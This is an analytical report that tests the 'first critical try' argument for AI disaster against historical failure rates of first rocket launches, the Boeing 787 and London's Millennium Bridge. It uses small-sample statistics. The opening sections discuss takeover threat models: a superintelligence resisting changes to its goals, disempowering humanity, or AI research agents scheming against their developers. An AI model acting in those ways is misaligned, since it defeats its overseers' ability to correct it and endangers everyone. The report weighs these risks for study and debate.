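# How Often Novel Complex Systems Work on the First Attempt, and What That Says About Deploying Advanced AI

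## The argument from past first attempts

The argument from past first attempts is a reason to expect that deploying very powerful artificial intelligence will go badly. In engineering, people who build something new and complicated rarely get all of it right the first time, and they usually succeed later by studying what broke. If an AI system were capable enough to overpower its makers, a serious failure might leave nobody able to study it, so the makers would need to succeed at the first real use.

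The best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 he wrote that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and the first critical try is the first time one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He defended the point at length in 2026, using lost Mars probes and the French defences of 1940 as comparisons.

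Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, quotes their claim that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap." Adler explains that they believe people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they solved flight, if they had enough tries.

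### The four premises

These writers do not set the argument out as a numbered list, but it comes to this:

1. Most novel complex systems fail in some important way on their first real use.
2. Deploying an AI able to overpower its makers would be such a first use, and it would allow no correction, meaning that nobody could find and repair a fault before it did irreversible damage.
3. The failure would be of the fatal kind, not a minor one.
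4. The record behind premise 1 is the right comparison for such a deployment.

Therefore the deployment is likely to end in disaster.

The argument is a statistical syllogism: most things of a certain kind turn out a certain way, this is a thing of that kind, so it will probably turn out that way. Such an inference can be sound and still be overturned by better information, such as evidence that the new case belongs to an unusual subgroup.

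Premise 2 is the most striking of the four, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is. Joe Carlsmith illustrates this in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) with the example of someone sipping from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would never learn from the mistake, so the sip counts as a critical try. Nobody worries about it, because poisoned bottles are extremely rare. The lack of a second chance makes failure more serious, and the argument estimates the likelihood of failure from the engineering record.

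People survived most of the failures in that record. The failures fall into four levels of severity: a defect, a missed objective, the loss of the system, and harm to people outside the project. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of comparable first attempts fail in some important way and that 10% of those failures harm outsiders. The chance that a first attempt harms outsiders is then 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. For the chance of a fatal outcome to exceed 50%, more than 83% of the failures would have to be fatal. So a high failure rate under premise 1 does not make disaster likely unless premise 3 is also strong.

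Some people take the argument seriously without believing that disaster is likely. Adler does not share the book's certainty, but considers even a 1–2% chance of human extinction an outlandish risk to tolerate if people can do anything about it. The 6% in the illustration would be alarming by that standard if "harm to outsiders" meant everyone's death, but in the historical record it almost never does.

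### Where the disagreements lie

Critics dispute every premise. Against premise 1, the computer scientist Boaz Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that came home. This is a serious objection to any argument from examples, since a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without the number of attempts. Barak allows that the omission would make sense if AI had a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. That seems too generous. Such a threshold would make one failure far worse, but estimating how likely that failure is would still require counting the successes.

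Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complex technical things right on the first try, as with the moon landing. They generally do so by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* gives the more ordinary example of a bridge, which engineers do not need to build a hundred times to get right. For Carlsmith, much of the worry about AI depends on whether safe experiments can teach developers enough, which is a separate question from whether they get only one critical try.

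Premise 2 has its own critics, among them Barak, who expects capabilities to grow continuously and so to leave developers more than one chance.

Adler supports premise 3 with three claims, none of which rests on engineering history. The first is that today's training methods nudge an AI's behaviour without fixing its goals precisely, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody intended. The second is that it would achieve those goals best if humans were not thriving, because humans use resources and might build a rival. The third is that it would be capable enough to achieve its goals despite any reasonable precautions people had taken.

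Josh Clymer responds in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) that these considerations are consistent with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. He describes how things could go well. Developers train AI agents of roughly human ability to follow instructions on research tasks that people can still check. They then ask those agents to build a slightly more capable successor that also follows instructions, and repeat the process, so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Clymer reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. The dispute is then about whether an agent that can do a year's worth of research is already likely to scheme against its developers, which the record of past rocket launches can't settle.

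Other reviewers think the book takes too much for granted here. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a single superintelligent AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter, and spend little space justifying this. Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) also considers the case open.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who make this argument, concede a lot on premise 4. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their book, they answer the title question with "Yes" and add that the analogies "only apply in narrow ways". Some of the differences would make AI easier. Developers who fully understood AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks, whereas a reactor designer cannot choose the laws of physics. However, nobody is near that level of understanding. They think more of the differences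 make AI harder. Nuclear weapons do not make plans, copy themselves or improve themselves, and engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it.

If the analogies are that narrow, a failure rate from rocketry cannot simply carry over to AI. They still support a weaker inference, that if careful engineers often fail at problems they understand well, they should expect to do no better at a problem they understand poorly. This inference doesn't require an exact failure rate, but it does assume that AI is at least as hard as the older problems in the respects that matter, and judging whether it is requires studying AI itself. Quintin Pope doubts that the usual comparisons are apt. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that machine learning is unlike computer security, because a system in training does not face adversaries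 to the same extent, and suggests child-rearing as a better analogy.

### An inference from one rocket

When SpaceX first launched its complete Starship rocket in 2023, the rocket blew up before reaching orbit. Yudkowsky commented that someone whose most powerful rocket does not reach orbit and land safely on its first flight may be a great rocket executive but is not qualified to run a company building human-level AI, and that no other human is either. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies in *The rocket alignment problem part 2* (2023). The investor Paul Graham objected that the risks in the two cases are totally different, and Jeffrey Ladish said that SpaceX's plans never depended on a perfect first flight. Yudkowsky answered that this was beside the point, because a species able to build a superintelligence correctly on the first try, in a hurry, would find a rocket easy by comparison,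 and its rockets would not explode.

The best reply came from a commenter under Mowshowitz's post, who asked how much more SpaceX would have had to spend to succeed on the first attempt. An extra 10% would be a real but manageable cost. Double the cost would be a problem, though nowhere near doom, and ten times the cost would be a hard political problem. SpaceX did not try very hard to avoid failure, so the explosion shows only that avoiding it would have cost something, perhaps 1% or 10% more.

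In any dataset of first attempts, the failure rate depends on both what builders can do and how much failure they are willing to accept. When a company would lose only some hardware and a few months in a crash, a high failure rate may reflect a sensible decision to spend less on preparation. Builders who cannot accept failure will spend more on preparation, so their records are more relevant to AI if AI developers would do the same.

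### Base rates and the outside view

A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. If a train ran late on 10 of the last 40 mornings, its base rate of lateness is 25%.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes the base rate for a new case. Suppose a commuter's train was late on 10 of 40 past mornings. It snowed on five of those mornings, and the train was late on four of the five. If it is snowing today, the class of all mornings gives a 25% chance of a late train, and the class of snowy mornings gives 80%. The snowy mornings are more like today, but five is a small sample.

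Forecasters take the *outside view* when they predict a case from the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* when they predict it from its own details. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they add up the days for the plumber, the electrician and the tiler and arrive at four weeks. They take the outside view if they estimate about eight weeks because their neighbours say most kitchens on the street took that long.

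Premises 1 and 4 together are an outside view of AI. The case for premise 3 is an inside view, since it reasons from how developers train AI systems and what goals such systems might have. The argument therefore combines the two, and even many examples of failed rockets cannot make up for a weakness in the case for premise 3.

The choice of reference class can reverse a forecast. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* contrasts modern aviation with a programmer's new piece of code. Flying is safe by default after decades of engineering and a culture of checklists, and a disaster often takes several independent failures at once. A new program crashes by default because a single bug is enough to stop it, and when the programmer fixes the bug that stopped the first run, another one stops the next. Airliners and programs are both complex, so complexity alone does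 not settle which of them AI resembles. Novelty is a better guide, but forecasters who agree that AI is novel can still disagree about its reference class, so they need a method for weighing one class against another.

### Estimating a failure rate from a few attempts

Records of first attempts are often short. If three new systems of some kind have all worked first time, the raw failure rate is 0 out of 3, but nobody should conclude that the next one cannot fail. A standard estimate for small samples, with *r* failures in *n* attempts, is

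(*r* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate *p* (the prior) and updates it with data. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when there is little earlier information, is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1. Updating one adds the number of failures to the first parameter and the number of successes to the second, which here gives a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 0.5 and *n* − *r* + 0.5. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which is the formula above. Using this prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the record.

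For 0 failures in 3 attempts, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.02% to about 54%, so three successful first attempts are compatible with a system that almost never fails and with one that fails half the time. If the true failure rate were 30%, three successes in a row would still happen about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

| Failures | Attempts | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
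|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12.5% | 0.02% to 54% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.5% | 46% to 99.98% |
| 0 | 30 | 1.6% | below 0.01% to 8% |
| 15 | 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |

The prior matters when data are scarce. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, gives (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2) instead, or 20% after the same three successes. After 30 successes with no failures, the estimate is 1.6% with the earlier prior and 3.1% with the uniform one.

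The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and share one underlying failure rate. Three flights of the same rocket violate this assumption because its engineers learn between flights. An estimate for first attempts should instead count the first flights of three different rockets. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from having few cases. If the cases are poorly chosen, adding more of the same kind will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

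Testing premise 1 is mainly a matter of counting, once "novel", "first attempt" and "success" are defined. The sections on rockets and spacecraft, software and chips, drugs, large infrastructure, first attempts that worked, and AI systems at their first release provide those counts. The counts separate failures by severity, so they also test premise 3, as far as historical evidence can. Premise 2 depends on whether an AI deployment can be a first attempt with no chance to correct mistakes. Testing premise 4 requires asking which past cases resemble such a deployment, and what a forecaster should do when those cases support different forecasts.

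## What counts as novel, as a first attempt and as a success

Before collecting data on how often first attempts fail, an analyst has to decide which systems are new, what counts as one attempt, and how badly an attempt must go to be a failure. These decisions can change the answer more than the data do. *First flight facts*, published in The Space Review after SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 rocket in 2006, describes "new vehicle" and "failure" as the hardest terms to define in a study of rocket debuts.

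### Degrees of novelty

Few systems are new in every respect. The Delta 2 rockets of 2006 used an engine descended from one on Vanguard, the first American space rocket. The rocket that launched Sputnik had even more in common with the Soyuz rockets supplying the space station that year. The Space Review counts a rocket as new only if it does not derive directly from an existing one, though it may share some components. This excludes old rockets with new names, but an analyst still has to judge how directly a rocket derives from an earlier one.

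A system can be novel because its design is new, it will operate in a new environment, its developer has never built one before, or it combines proven parts in a new way. The developer's experience seems to matter a great deal for rockets, since novice firms failed on their first launches more than twice as often as experienced ones.

A familiar part can become novel in a new environment. Makers of phones and electric vehicles already had experience with lithium-ion batteries, some of it bad, when Boeing chose them for its 787 airliner. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had little experience with them in commercial aircraft. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) classed the batteries as a "novel or unusual design feature" and set nine safety requirements.

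Redesigns are harder to classify. SpaceX's Starship rocket made its 12th flight in May 2026, the first after what Universe Today's *SpaceX's Next-Gen Starship Doesn't Fire on All Engines During First Test* calls a thorough redesign of both stages, the engines and the launch site. The booster failed to relight all the engines it needed for its return and hit the sea hard. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports that the FAA ruled the flight a mishap. It counts as a first flight only if an analyst classifies rockets by design rather than by name. Even then, it is weaker evidence about first attempts than Starship's first flight in 2023, because the engineers had 11 earlier flights to learn from.

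### What makes up one attempt

A first attempt can be the first use of a part or test article, the first mission of a complete system, or an entire first programme, which may include many missions. Suppose a rocket has 100 essential parts, each of which works 99% of the time, and that they fail independently. All of them work on 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of flights, so the failure rate is 1% per part but 63% per flight.

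Counting programmes instead of flights can lower the failure rate again. If a company can afford three flights, each with an independent 50% chance of failure, the chance that all three fail is only 12.5% (0.5³). The chance that at least one fails is 87.5%. Someone arguing about AI could cite any of these figures. For a system whose first serious failure would be final, the first flight's failure rate is the relevant one, because later flights could not make up for that failure.

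A first attempt here means a system's first use in the real conditions it was built for, regardless of earlier testing. For an airliner, this is the start of passenger service, which follows many months of test flights without passengers. Engineers can fire a rocket's engines on the ground and model the rest, but they can fully test the rocket only by launching it. So the first launch of a complete rocket counts as a first attempt, even if its developer calls it a test.

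### Four levels of failure

"Success" can mean that nothing went wrong, that the system met its objectives, that it survived, or that nobody was harmed. Even for rocket launches, two common definitions give different failure rates. About 6% of launches after 1980 failed in their mission, but only about 3% failed to reach any orbit.

The severity scale separates these meanings, and its levels resemble distinctions in US launch law. The eCFR's *Organization and Definitions*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an "anomaly" as any departure from what is normal or expected, and lists nine kinds of more serious event that count as a "mishap".

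| Level | Failure | What it covers | Closest term in US launch law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | A fault that leaves the system able to do its job | Anomaly |
| 2 | Missed objective | The system survives but does not do something its builders planned | Mishap: failure to complete a launch or reentry as planned |
| 3 | Loss of the system | Destruction, or permanent loss of use | Mishap: unplanned permanent loss of the vehicle |
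| 4 | Harm to people outside the project | Death, serious injury or substantial damage to their property | Mishap: death or serious injury, or substantial damage to unrelated property |

Each case is recorded at the highest level it reaches. It need not pass through the others, since a drug can cure a disease and still injure some patients. A temporary withdrawal from service is level 2. Passengers and customers count as outsiders, but staff and test crews do not. This distinction fits the worry about AI, because most of the people at risk would have had no part in building the system. It also means a crash that kills a test pilot is only level 3, so deaths inside a project need a separate mention.

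Official categories often mix these levels. Under U.S. Air Force rules, the most serious class of mishap includes any fatality, any damage of $2.5 million or more, and the permanent loss of a space vehicle's main capability. A satellite that stops working in orbit without hurting anyone can therefore be in the same class as a fatal accident, so the rate of such mishaps would be a poor measure of how often people get hurt.

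The severity scale records harm but not near misses. US launch law treats a high risk of death or serious injury as a mishap even if everyone escapes unhurt. The same event might be only level 2 or 3 on the scale. This is tolerable for most purposes, but an analyst who uses the scale to estimate how often a system *could* have harmed outsiders will get too low an answer.

### Starship's first flight

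On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its complete Starship rocket for the first time, with an upper stage, also called Starship, on top of a booster called Super Heavy. The plan was for the upper stage to fly most of the way around the Earth and come down near Hawaii after 90 minutes. According to The Space Review's *Grading on a suborbital curve*, three of the booster's 33 engines were off 15 seconds after liftoff. More failed on the way up, the rocket began to tumble after about two and a half minutes, and the two stages never separated. The rocket's destruct system ended the flight just before four minutes, and SpaceX employees cheered.

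They had some reason to, because four days earlier SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the flight would probably fail "if by success one means reaching orbit", and that he mainly hoped the rocket would clear the launch pad. On the company's webcast, an engineering manager defined success as "anything that we learn that helps improve the future builds", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Massive Starship rocket explodes after launch; SpaceX calls it a ‘win’*. Davis (2023), in *SpaceX's Starship test flight succeeds despite not reaching orbit*, called the flight a success because it met the goal of clearing the tower. The webcast's standard is much weaker, and almost no flight could fail it, because engineers usually learn something from an explosion.

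In a letter to SpaceX, however, the regulator classed the flight as a mishap (FAA, 2023). The foundation under the launch pad had broken up at liftoff, the rocket had left its planned course, and it had taken unexpectedly long to break apart after the destruct command. That delay is more worrying than the loss of the rocket, since the destruct system exists to protect people on the ground. SpaceX's investigation led to 63 corrective actions.

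The flight missed its objectives and destroyed the vehicle, so it is at least level 3. Whether it reached level 4 depends on how much harm to outsiders that level requires. *SpaceX can’t launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (Texas Tribune, 2023) reported that debris and sand fell on sensitive habitat and nearby communities, and residents of one town reported a few broken windows. The FAA's letter cites three of the nine kinds of mishap: malfunction of a safety-critical system, damage to the project's own property and loss of the vehicle. It does not cite injury or substantial damage to outsiders, so the flight stays at level 3.

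The choice of unit also affects how Starship's record looks. SpaceX had been flying test vehicles since a 150-metre hop in August 2019 (NASASpaceflight, *Starship conducts maiden launch*, 2023), and had flown the upper stage several times at low altitude, usually ending in a crash or an explosion. The April 2023 flight was novel largely because it combined that stage with a booster that had never flown. If the unit is the whole programme, the outcome looks much better. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th flight, in September 2026 (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). On the next flight the launch tower caught the returning upper stage, though the booster exploded (PBS News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026).

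A count of official mishaps would miss some failures, because a developer can arrange for certain losses not to count. Under the eCFR's rule on "test-induced damage", damage is not a mishap if the company cleared that kind of damage with the FAA beforehand, nobody dies or is seriously injured, no property outside the project is damaged, and no hazardous debris leaves the agreed area. The Texas news site MyRGV reported that before Starship's fourth flight, the FAA agreed to exempt a loss from any of three causes, such as heat shield failure. SpaceX lost both stages on the ninth flight, in May 2025, and *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* reports that the agency exempted the booster and investigated only the upper stage.

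This is sensible for a regulator whose job is to protect the public. But a forecaster who treated the FAA's list of mishaps as a list of failures would miss some lost rockets. Calling a flight a test doesn't make it safe for people outside the project. Starship's route crossed busy Caribbean airspace, where the FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" effects on air traffic. Three of the five rockets launched in 2025 exploded at unexpected points, and ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the actual effects were far different from those the FAA had predicted.

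### The Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 airliner succeeded on its first attempt if we count its maiden flight as the attempt. It took off near Seattle on 15 December 2009 and landed about three hours later, at the start of a test programme that Boeing (2009) planned to carry out with six aircraft.

Three years later, the 787 was in passenger service. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at one of its lithium-ion batteries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators then grounded every 787 in operation, a total of 50 aircraft according to Flying's *NTSB Cites ‘Thermal Runaway’ in Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. The grounding lasted almost four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA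 for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014).

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. That cell overheated and set off the other seven, a process called thermal runaway. Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent its contents about once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second such event happened. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of events by then would have been at most about 0.005, and the chance of two or more would have been roughly 1 in 74,000. The estimate was therefore almost certainly wrong.

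People can know what is new about a system, write rules for it, and still get it wrong. One of the FAA's nine requirements in 2007 was that the battery's design rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. But the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, did not test the battery under the most severe conditions it could meet in service, and it tested a version that differed from the final design. Boeing's analysis did not consider that a short circuit in one cell could spread to the whole battery. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing.

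The same history gives very different failure rates depending on what counts as an attempt. The one maiden flight had no failures. If flights in service averaged five hours, there were two battery failures in about 10,000 flights, or 0.02%. If the attempt is the introduction of a new airliner, there was one attempt and it led to a grounding. Each figure answers a reasonable question. A passenger would want the failure rate per flight, while someone asking whether Boeing got a new design right first time would want the last figure.

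The grounding was a level 2 failure, since the aircraft survived but could not carry passengers. However, a firefighter in Boston suffered minor injuries. If any injury to an outsider were enough for level 4, the case would be at the same level as a crash that killed everyone on board.

### London's Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* puts the crowd that day at more than 100,000, with at most 2,000 people on the bridge at once. The bridge began to sway from side to side. *Dynamic Results* (Taylor, 2002), an article about the shock absorbers that later fixed the problem, describes pedestrians holding on to the handrails. The authorities limited the number of people on the bridge the next day and closed it the day after.

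The engineers soon explained the sway in Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). A crowd's footsteps push a bridge slightly to each side. As the deck moves, people adjust their steps to steady themselves and fall into time with the movement, which makes their pushes add up. The bridge's damping, which resists this motion, was only about 1% of the level at which a displaced structure returns to rest without swinging back and forth. Without further pushes, each swing would have been only about 6% smaller than the last.

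The bridge is level 2, the same as the 787, because its purpose was to let people walk across the river, and two days after opening they couldn't. By a structural definition it was a success, since it did not break and, according to Sudjic (2016) in *The bridge that wobbled*, nobody was even bruised. The repair involved 91 dampers, and The Hindu reports that the bridge's trust raised over £5 million for the work.

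It is less clear what was novel about the London Millennium Bridge. Its design was unusually slender, and *The London Millennium Footbridge*, a paper by its engineers (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), calls the movement unexpected. However, Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that later tests found the effect had nothing to do with the bridge's particular form, and that many other bridges would move in the same way under a similar crowd. If so, the case is better evidence that an ordinary weakness can go unnoticed until enough people arrive at once than that unusual bridges fail.

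### Biases in the record

Those other bridges count as successes, although they have the same weakness. Some faults appear only under conditions that a system may not meet for years, or ever. Tests can miss these faults if they don't reproduce those conditions. SpaceX had fired Starship's booster on the pad two months before the launch, but the engines ran at half power, so the test didn't reveal the danger to the concrete. Hidden faults make failure look rarer than it is, especially for recent systems, which have had less time to reveal them. An analyst can reduce this bias by following every system for the same length of time after its first use.

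Projects that builders cancel before first use have no first attempt to count. If builders tend to cancel projects that are going badly, the record overstates how often first attempts would succeed if every project went ahead. It may still be a fair guide for a developer who would also cancel a bad project. Firms that quit between attempts skew the record in a similar way. In The Space Review's figures, novice rocket firms do much better on their third launch than on their first, but that is as much because firms give up after two launches as because they learn.

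Fame has the opposite effect. Sudjic's essay on the Millennium Bridge appeared 16 years after the bridge swayed, while few people write essays about footbridges that opened without incident. Examples collected from memory or press coverage will therefore overrepresent failures, which was Barak's complaint about the accidents in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A complete list of attempts, such as every orbital launch since 1980, largely avoids this problem because it includes the successes that got little attention.

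Developers who set their own success criteria usually lower the reported failure rate. The best protection against this is to judge a first attempt by its detailed plan. For Starship, the plan was a 90-minute flight ending near Hawaii, which is much more demanding than clearing the launch tower. This standard is a little harsh on developers who say they expect to miss the plan, but it treats all developers alike.

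There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. In a complete list, where fame matters little, the other biases mostly make first attempts look more successful than they were. In a collection of well-known cases, the bias from fame probably outweighs the others.

From here on, this report gives the unit, the kind of novelty and the severity level with every failure rate. For the 787, the entry would be one all-new airliner design, followed through its first 52,000 flight hours, with a level 2 failure. For Starship in 2023, it would be one flight of a new combination of stages, one of which had flown before, with a level 3 failure.

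## New rockets and spacecraft

Rockets are a good starting point because orbital launches are hard to hide, so public logs include nearly all of them, and most failures happen within minutes, so few faults surface years later. About half of all new rockets have failed on their first flight. The failure rate is about 10% if "new" includes modified versions of rockets that already fly, and 73% for developers who have never built a successful rocket.

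In this section, a failure means level 2 or higher unless otherwise noted. Losing a rocket and the satellite it carries is level 3, because the satellite counts here as part of the system, even though customers own most satellites. Level 4 is for harm to people who had nothing aboard.

### First flights since Sputnik

Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, found that 44% of rocket families failed outright on their first orbital attempt. The count, based on a launch log kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, was 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. When SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1 in 2006, many people had called the loss normal because they believed most new rockets fail the first time. Day's count shows that this belief was wrong, though not by much.

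The Space Review's study of debuts since 1980 argues against counting the earliest launches, because almost nobody knew how to build a rocket then. That is reasonable, but leaving them out makes little difference to Day's list. Of the 26 families that first flew before 1980, 12 failed outright on their first flight (46%), compared with 9 of the 22 that came later (41%). Engineers learned a great deal in between, but they also attempted more ambitious rockets, and newcomers had to learn much of it again.

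The Space Review counted 29 debuts of truly new rockets between January 1980 and March 2002, of which 14 (48%) failed. The failure rate was 33% for experienced developers and 73% for novices.

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) covers almost the same period as The Space Review's count and also includes 29 flights. It lists 8 failures in 11 attempts by developers with no earlier success, the same 73%. For experienced developers it lists 5 failures in 18 attempts, one fewer than the 6 implied by The Space Review's 33%.

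Their definitions of failure probably explain this. The FAA measures how often a launch could endanger the public, so it counts a fault in orbit only if the faulty stage also runs, or could run, before the rocket reaches orbit, when a fault might drop debris on someone. The Space Review counts any launch that leaves its payload in a poor orbit. If a stage used only in space left a satellite too low, The Space Review would record a failure and the FAA would not. Neither source names the flight, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

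The FAA's definition also excludes some serious accidents. A flight begins when the rocket moves off its platform, whether or not anyone intended it to, so an explosion on the pad before then doesn't count as a flight failure. The guide says analysts should treat such explosions as a separate risk.

*Analysis and Data* (2013), by Seradata, a company that sells a launch database, gives a similar rate for a later period. It lists 22 "brand new" rockets that first flew between 1990 and 2013, and 11 of those first flights failed. Seradata concluded that new rockets were becoming more reliable because only 3 of the 10 debuts since 2000 failed. Ten flights are too few to show this, since three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9% to 61%. The list also omits a Chinese failure in 2002 that appears on Day's list.

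### Why NASA's figure is lower

The lowest estimated failure rate, about 10%, comes from *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018). Using a NASA database, they counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new American rockets since 1980.

Part of the difference comes from the list's broad definition of a new vehicle, which includes any rocket with a new engine, a different upper stage or another arrangement of strap-on boosters. The list has nine configurations of the Atlas V, all with the same first stage. Most of the first flights were therefore closer to tests of a redesign than of an all-new rocket. The list also leaves out every developer with fewer than five successful launches, which excludes most of the flights used to calculate the 73% figure.

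These choices are sensible for NASA, which wanted an estimate for a rocket built by experienced engineers, partly from components that had flown before. But they make the figure a poor guide to the first flight of an unfamiliar vehicle.

The table applies the small-sample method from the introduction to each count.

| Class of flights | Source | Failures | Raw rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
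| First flights of rocket families, 1957 to 2006 | Day | 21 of 48 | 44% | 30% to 58% |
| Truly new rockets, 1980 to 2002 | The Space Review | 14 of 29 | 48% | 31% to 66% |
| The same, novice developers | FAA | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43% to 92% |
| The same, experienced developers | FAA | 5 of 18 | 28% | 11% to 51% |
| "Brand new" rockets, 1990 to 2013 | Seradata | 11 of 22 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| First two flights of new US models and variants, experienced developers | Cross and Vesely | 15 of 151 | 10% | 6% to 15% |

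Many of the same flights appear in several rows, so the agreement around 45% to 50% is weaker evidence than it looks. The intervals for NASA's class and for novices do not overlap, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. Quoting a failure rate for new rockets therefore means assuming, perhaps without noticing, how new the rocket is and how experienced its builders are.

### Debuts from 2023 to 2026

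None of these counts covers the recent boom in launches. The next table lists orbital debuts from January 2023 to 5 December 2026. A rocket counts as new if it has a new name or number, and as a variant if only the letter in its name or its booster arrangement has changed. Long March 12 is therefore new, but Long March 12A is a variant. This rule is crude, but it leaves little room to choose cases that suit a conclusion.

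| Year | Reached orbit | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tianlong-2; a South Korean solid-fuel rocket | RS1, Qaem 100, H3, Terran 1, Starship, Chollima-1 |
| 2024 | Vulcan, Gravity-1, Long March 12; Ariane 6 (partly failed) | KAIROS |
| 2025 | New Glenn, Zhuque-3 | Spectrum, Eris, HANBIT-Nano |
| 2026 | Kinetica 2, Soyuz-5, Long March 10B, Vikram-1, Pallas-1 | Ceres-2, Tianlong-3 |

Twelve of the 25 failed, or 48%, with an interval from 30% to 67%. The Space Review found the same percentage for 1980 to 2002, so the improvement Seradata saw in 2013 either did not last or was never real. Long March 12A and 12B both reached orbit, so counting them as new rockets would lower the failure rate to 12 of 27 (44%).

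The failure rate is higher if flights are judged against their detailed plans. Ariane 6 delivered 9 of its 11 payloads to the right orbits in July 2024, according to Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025), and released the other two at the wrong altitudes after a small power unit failed. Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) calls New Glenn's debut "near-flawless", but its booster did not land as planned, and neither did Zhuque-3's. By this stricter standard, all three flights are level 2 failures, and the total is at least 15 of 25 (60%).

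Experience made less difference than it had before. Developers who had never reached orbit failed in 6 of 11 debuts (55%), and the others failed in 6 of 14 (43%). With so few flights, that gap could easily be due to chance. Adding The Space Review's figures for the 29 flights from 1980 to 2002 brings the totals to 14 failures in 22 flights for new developers (64%) and 12 in 32 for the rest (38%), although the two datasets define experience slightly differently. New developers probably do fail more often, but "more than twice as often" may overstate the difference.

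Modified rockets failed much less often on their first flights than new ones. Two of the 14 variants that debuted in 2025 and 2026 failed outright (14%), compared with five of the 12 new rockets (42%). The two variants that failed were the second version of Starship and the most powerful version of Vulcan. The rate for variants is close to NASA's 10%, so the novelty of the design seems to explain much of the difference between NASA's figure and the others.

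A first failure can end a programme. Relativity Space retired Terran 1 after a single failed flight to work on a larger rocket. ABL's RS1 had failed two months before that flight, and the company later gave up on orbital launches and turned to missiles (Kulu, 2025, *Small Launchers 2025*). Nobody died in either failure, but neither rocket had the second and third flights on which other companies corrected their mistakes.

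### Harm on the ground

Nearly all these failures were level 2 or 3. None of the 12 failed debuts since 2023 is known to have killed anyone outside the project.

When China first launched the Long March 3B in February 1996, the rocket veered off course just after liftoff and hit a hillside near a village. Chinese authorities reported six deaths and 57 injuries. Seradata's list of 22 first flights includes 11 failures, and this was the only one to reach level 4. That is about 9% of the failures and about 5% of the first flights, with an interval for the second figure from under 1% to about 19%. One case is very little to go on, but the 9% happens to be close to the 10% that the introduction used for illustration.

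The share is low partly because people prepare for failure. Most launch sites face the sea or empty land, and most rockets carry a system that destroys them if they veer off course. Launch engineers know roughly where the danger will be and can move people away from it.

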